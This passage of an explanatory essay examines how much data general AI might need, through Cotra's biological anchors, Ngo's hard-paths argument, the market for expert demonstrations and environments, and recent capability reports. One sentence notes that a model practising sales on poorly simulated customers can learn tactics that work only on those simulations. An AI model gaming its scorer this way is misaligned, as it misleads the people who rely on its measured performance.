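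His main evidence is the history of AI. The programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do nothing else, though people once thought these games required general intelligence. Training improves a network's score on particular tasks, and that score doesn't directly reward skill at other tasks. Even where a general intelligence would score highest, training could get stuck with a collection of narrow tricks, because every small change from there would lower the score.

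The human example doesn't show how closely training data must resemble the real world, because of the observation selection effect described earlier. Ngo therefore imagines giving an animal species as many neurons as people have, with no added weight or energy use, and letting only its brain evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most species still wouldn't reach advanced mathematics. Some are too solitary for language to be useful, and others have no hands to use complicated tools. If general intelligence required all of dexterous fingers, long childhoods, large groups and teaching, a training world might need a counterpart for each, and flexible use of objects would be hard to simulate even by itself.

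One reader objected that the lack of a good simulator had not held back progress on Go, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved environments. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. Another reader pointed out that language was hard to evolve because speakers need listeners who already understand, whereas AI can start with human language. Ngo agreed, and he also accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, suggested that the environment mattered less than he had thought. The models that later learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are further evidence for this view.

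Companies now spend heavily on environments, though not the kind Ngo had in mind. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from expert demonstrations and practice environments. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to write market research. A practice environment gives the model a task and checks the result. The model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

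Patel explains that this process also needs demonstrations, because a model can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts will include at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 in a million, they will include one only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the model will nearly always learn nothing. Imitating an expert first can raise the chance enough for practice to work.

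Demonstrations also record the steps that finished work leaves out. Forethought gives the example of spreadsheets that forecast a company's finances. Models have seen plenty of completed ones but few records of people building them, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to supply such records. For software, start-ups such as Mechanize have models rebuild existing programs.

This market supports Ngo's view that the supply of training environments can hold AI back. It is weaker evidence for hard paths, because companies are mostly buying environments that cover one profession at a time, and they may do so because current models need so much practice at each skill. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras could collect 300 years of experience of a job in four months, which would be far more than enough for a learner as efficient as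 a person.

Unlike demonstrations, practice environments can make a model better than any expert who contributed, as AlphaZero became at chess. But the environment must score results correctly. A computer can check exactly whether a chess game is won or a program works. To practise selling, a model needs simulated customers who react as real ones would, or it will learn tactics that work only on the simulated customers.

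## How much data should we expect general intelligence to need?

By some estimates a few hundred million words could be enough for a general intelligence, while others imply more experience than all the people who ever lived have had. They differ mainly in what they assume about inheritance:

- An estimate based on a human lifetime assumes that engineers can give a machine something as good as a newborn's inheritance, so that it needs only the data a person gets after birth.
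- An estimate that extrapolates from current training assumes that the machine starts with almost nothing and has to make up for it with data.
- An estimate based on evolution assumes that a search has to find the inheritance again.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the draft report that contains the evolution anchor, includes all three kinds of estimate. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world. Cotra estimated computation, but we can work out the amounts of data her figures imply.

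### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, when she supposes people are most productive. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, that is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 5 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4. If machines learned as efficiently as children, companies could have afforded to train a general intelligence years ago.

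She doesn't expect them to, so she multiplies the figure by about 1,000. One reason is that GPT-3 had already been trained on the equivalent of 100 lifetimes of reading. Another is a rough comparison of technology with nature, in which artificial versions of natural things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, objects and language, and engineers might need some trial and error to build these in.

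Cotra then lowers the probability of the smallest amounts of compute, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little. This raises the median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. She thinks the lifetime anchor has only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

The company track record she cites is good evidence that nobody knew how to build such a learner in 2020, but weaker evidence about what building one would take once somebody knew how. The lifetime anchor also treats what we inherit from evolution as a modest addition, while Dynomight thinks it could be very hard to reproduce.

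### How data grows with size and with delayed feedback

Cotra's neural-network anchors assume that engineers train a network about as powerful as a brain with methods like those of 2020. The computation needed is:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

*F* is the number of FLOP the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, Epoch AI explains, that amount of data is three or four words. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup> is the number of data points the model has to learn from. Cotra uses 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α in one example. With these values, a network ten times as large needs 6.3 times as many data points. Under the Chinchilla law, which came out later, it would need about ten times as many.

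*H* is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts text, the next token immediately shows whether the prediction was right, so *H* is about a second. When a model is learning to run a company, it might take a year to tell whether a decision was good, so each data point would take a year of experience.

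Cotra's central guess is a model that does 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, ten times as many as a brain, and has 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. The formula gives 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points. The model therefore needs 20 million years of experience if each data point takes a second, or 650 trillion years if each takes a year.

She considers three ranges for *H*: from a second to 17 minutes, from 17 minutes to 12 days, and from 12 days to 32 years. She takes the longest range seriously because she thinks transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write a learning algorithm that good by hand. If they can't, training would have to produce a network with a better way of learning than the one they wrote. To find out which of two networks is better at learning a trade, engineers would have to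 let both try, which could take months. Evolution similarly needed about a generation to select the better learner.

Several things can shorten the wait. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Skills learned on short problems can also work on long ones, as the rules of addition do. Some lessons whose results take a long time to appear are simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players even though it planned only about two minutes ahead in games of about 20 minutes. Its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

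But even a small share of slow data points can account for most of the average time per data point. If 99 per cent of data points take a second and 1 per cent take a year, the average is 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a model in which the shortest timescale gets a fixed share of the data, the next gets the same share of what is left, and so on. The average is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Cotra calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

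Her genome anchor still assumes a long wait for feedback on each data point, but it bases the number of data points on the size of the human genome (about 750 million bytes) instead of the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. She is sceptical of it, partly because mice have genomes about as large as ours. If the genome anchor were right, training a network the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost under $3 million in 2020, but nobody had done it.

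### Does the brain tell us anything about machines?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he expects the same to be true of computation. The objection also applies to data, since a child and a network may learn such different things from a word that a person's 200 million words are a poor guide to how many a machine needs.

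He also thinks such estimates are predictably too high, because the computation needed depends on how much researchers know about building minds, and they learn more every year. In 2006, someone told him that general intelligence was far off because evolution had used about 10<sup>43</sup> operations. He dismissed the figure as absurdly large, though he didn't know which method would need less computation. Estimates can also be too low. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

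Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had already argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the anchors are useful for bounding the date, even if they can't pinpoint it, and he repeated this in his reply to Yudkowsky. If an expensive method would work and companies will be able to afford it this century, he reasoned, somebody will probably build transformative AI by the end of it, using that method or a cheaper one. New ideas would only make it happen sooner.

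Yudkowsky responds to this kind of argument by saying that the expensive method might not work at all. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Later models have far surpassed GPT-3, which counts against his suspicion, though their developers also changed the training a great deal.

He was right about the direction of the error. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown much faster than she had assumed, mainly because the algorithms improved quickly.

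Karnofsky's argument works better for computation than for data. A company that can afford 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP still needs suitable data and environments for training. Cotra assumes in her probabilities that these exist, but they may not if Ngo's hard-paths hypothesis is right.

### The estimates side by side

The table uses Cotra's medians, converted into data by assuming that a model does 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and reads three tokens per subjective second. A lifetime here means 32 years.

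| Estimate | What happens to the inheritance | FLOP | Lifetimes of experience | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Supplied by the genome | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Lifetime anchor | Engineers match it, at some extra cost | 10<sup>28</sup> | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Neural network, short horizon | Data make up for it, with quick feedback | 10<sup>31</sup> | 1 million | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
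| Genome anchor | Training finds it again, in a genome-sized space | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 300 million | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Data make up for it, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 billion | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Neural network, long horizon | Data make up for it, with feedback after months or years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
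| Evolution anchor | A search as wasteful as evolution finds it again | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The last column converts all experience to text at reading speed, so the person's figure is higher than the number of words they encounter. In the lower rows, almost all the experience would have to come from simulations or practice, because people have not written nearly that much text.

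The data figures depend heavily on model size. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 11,000 lifetimes of data, which is more than the lifetime anchor allows. Its training still took at most 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because it is much smaller than the model in the table. As a rough check on the short-horizon row, the Chinchilla law of 20 tokens per parameter implies that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.

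### Why the average is misleading

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that engineers will fully match what humans inherit from evolution, so that one lifetime of data is enough. They give 50 per cent to the short-horizon estimate and 20 per cent to the evolution anchor. How much data should they expect to need?

The median is 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, because there is a 30 per cent chance of needing less and a 20 per cent chance of needing more. The average is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> tokens, two billion times the median, and almost all of it comes from the 20 per cent chance of needing 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> tokens.

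The average and the median are also sensitive to different probabilities. If the person lowers the probability of the evolution anchor from 20 to 2 per cent and moves the difference to the short-horizon estimate, the average falls tenfold but the median does not change. If they instead raise the probability of matching the inheritance from 30 to 51 per cent, taking the difference from the short-horizon estimate, the median falls a millionfold and the average stays the same.

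Cotra's own probabilities give a similar result. She puts 5 per cent on the lifetime anchor, 20 on the short horizon, 10 on the genome, 30 on the medium horizon, 15 on the long horizon and 10 on evolution. Treating each anchor as a single number gives a median of 10<sup>19</sup> tokens and an average above 10<sup>24</sup>. She leaves the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The amount of data needed in that case has no upper limit, so the average isn't really defined.

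A company can give up, so the probability that a particular amount of data will be enough is more useful to it than the average amount needed. The average would matter to someone who had promised to pay for however much data it took. In the first example, 10<sup>14</sup> tokens would have a 30 per cent chance of being enough, and 10<sup>16</sup> would have an 80 per cent chance.

### Do machines need to learn as efficiently as people?

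For many jobs, AI models probably don't need to learn from as little data as people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer would reach retirement age with most of the programs still unread. But a company can put a model through the same training quickly and then run as many copies as it likes.

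Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job that takes a person a year. If recording a year of someone's work costs $100,000, the data cost $100 million. Spread across a million working copies of the model, that is $100 per copy. But if only five people in the world do the job, collecting 1,000 years of experience would take 200 years, however much the developer pays.

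Inefficient learning therefore matters most in work that is rare, new or different every day. Patel thinks much of software engineering is like this and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly expects people to keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than companies can retrain their models. It concludes that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

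Cotra also expected models with short horizons to do useful work, such as answering customer-service calls. She thought a single model could transform the world only with human-like learning, because it would have to either pick up new jobs as people do or master fields of research that nobody had prepared it for.

### How far data-hungry training has gone

By late 2026, models had become much more capable without human-like efficiency than many people expected. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. What METR calls a time horizon measures the length of the task, whereas Cotra's horizon measures the wait for feedback during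 training.

These results support the idea that skills learned with quick feedback carry over to longer work. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, yet the longest of METR's tasks would take a skilled person more than three working days. We can't tell how far the skills carry over, because companies also train their models on long tasks and don't publish how long those tasks are.

In the same month, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had proved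 the conjecture before, so a model that learned from enormous amounts of data can go beyond what is in them. But mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Its literature is large and precise, and because formal proofs can be checked automatically, a model can practise and make mistakes as often as it needs to.

AI agents' progress on AI research is more uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. It puts their success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Differences in training data could explain some of this gap, though the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

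None of these results measures how much experience a model needs to learn something new. The people METR compares models with also have years of training, and the score doesn't account for how much data the models or the people have learned from. A better test would give a model and a skilled person the same short introduction to an unfamiliar field and compare them after a day, a week and a month. ARC-AGI-3, which uses short games, is the closest to this so far.

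### What people predict from the gap

People who agree that machines need far more data than humans draw different conclusions. Byrnes expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough for "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, to train a human-level AI from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that human-level AI is a long way off because nobody knows what is missing.

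Byrnes says his guess rests mainly on how little useful computation he thinks the brain does. A fast gaming chip does about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup>, as Cotra assumes, the chip would take over 300 years to repeat 32 years of a brain's work. If the brain does only 10<sup>13</sup>, as Moravec estimated, the chip would take about three years. His guess therefore requires both that the brain's computation be near the low end of these estimates and that researchers find an algorithm that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does.

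*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most ways of saving data will require more computation, because rewriting documents, imagining practice and replaying old experience all use more computation on each real example. The essay estimates that training a general intelligence would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer chip can provide. It also discusses EfficientZero V2, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. The essay gives about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though this version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current car computer has.

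This forecast depends on nobody finding a method that saves both data and computing. The essay describes one small exception, in which starting with cellular automata reduced both the text and the computing that a model needed. Its author expects researchers to use up such easy improvements, after which each further reduction in data will require more computing. Most methods so far have involved that tradeoff, but they all modify the same basic kind of training, so they don't tell us much about how much computing a different learning algorithm would need.

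Forethought expects AI systems to solve the problem of learning efficiently from data. Once they can do AI research as well as people, many copies could work on this at the same time. They could develop better training algorithms, improve learning from the prompt, generate practice data or look for an entirely new approach. Forethought thinks the resulting systems would probably learn at least as efficiently as a person, and that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of that.

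Under this plan, models must become good researchers while they still need large amounts of training data. Forethought accepts that they may need records of many different research tasks to do so. It also expects a lack of data about new methods to hinder models more than human researchers. Models understand the transformer well because they have been trained on millions of explanations and programs that use it. If they invent a replacement, they will have almost no text about it to learn from, so they may be worse at improving it than at improving the transformer. Forethought thinks models can deal with this by writing their own training material, and would be surprised if shortages of data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

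A shortage of computing power could be more serious. Some improvements appear only in very large training runs, so a system with thousands of ideas for learning from less data might be able to test only a few properly. Forethought accepts that this could prevent AI progress from speeding itself up. It is also unsure how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they did a few years ago, which makes it hard to judge how quickly even many AI researchers could close the gap.
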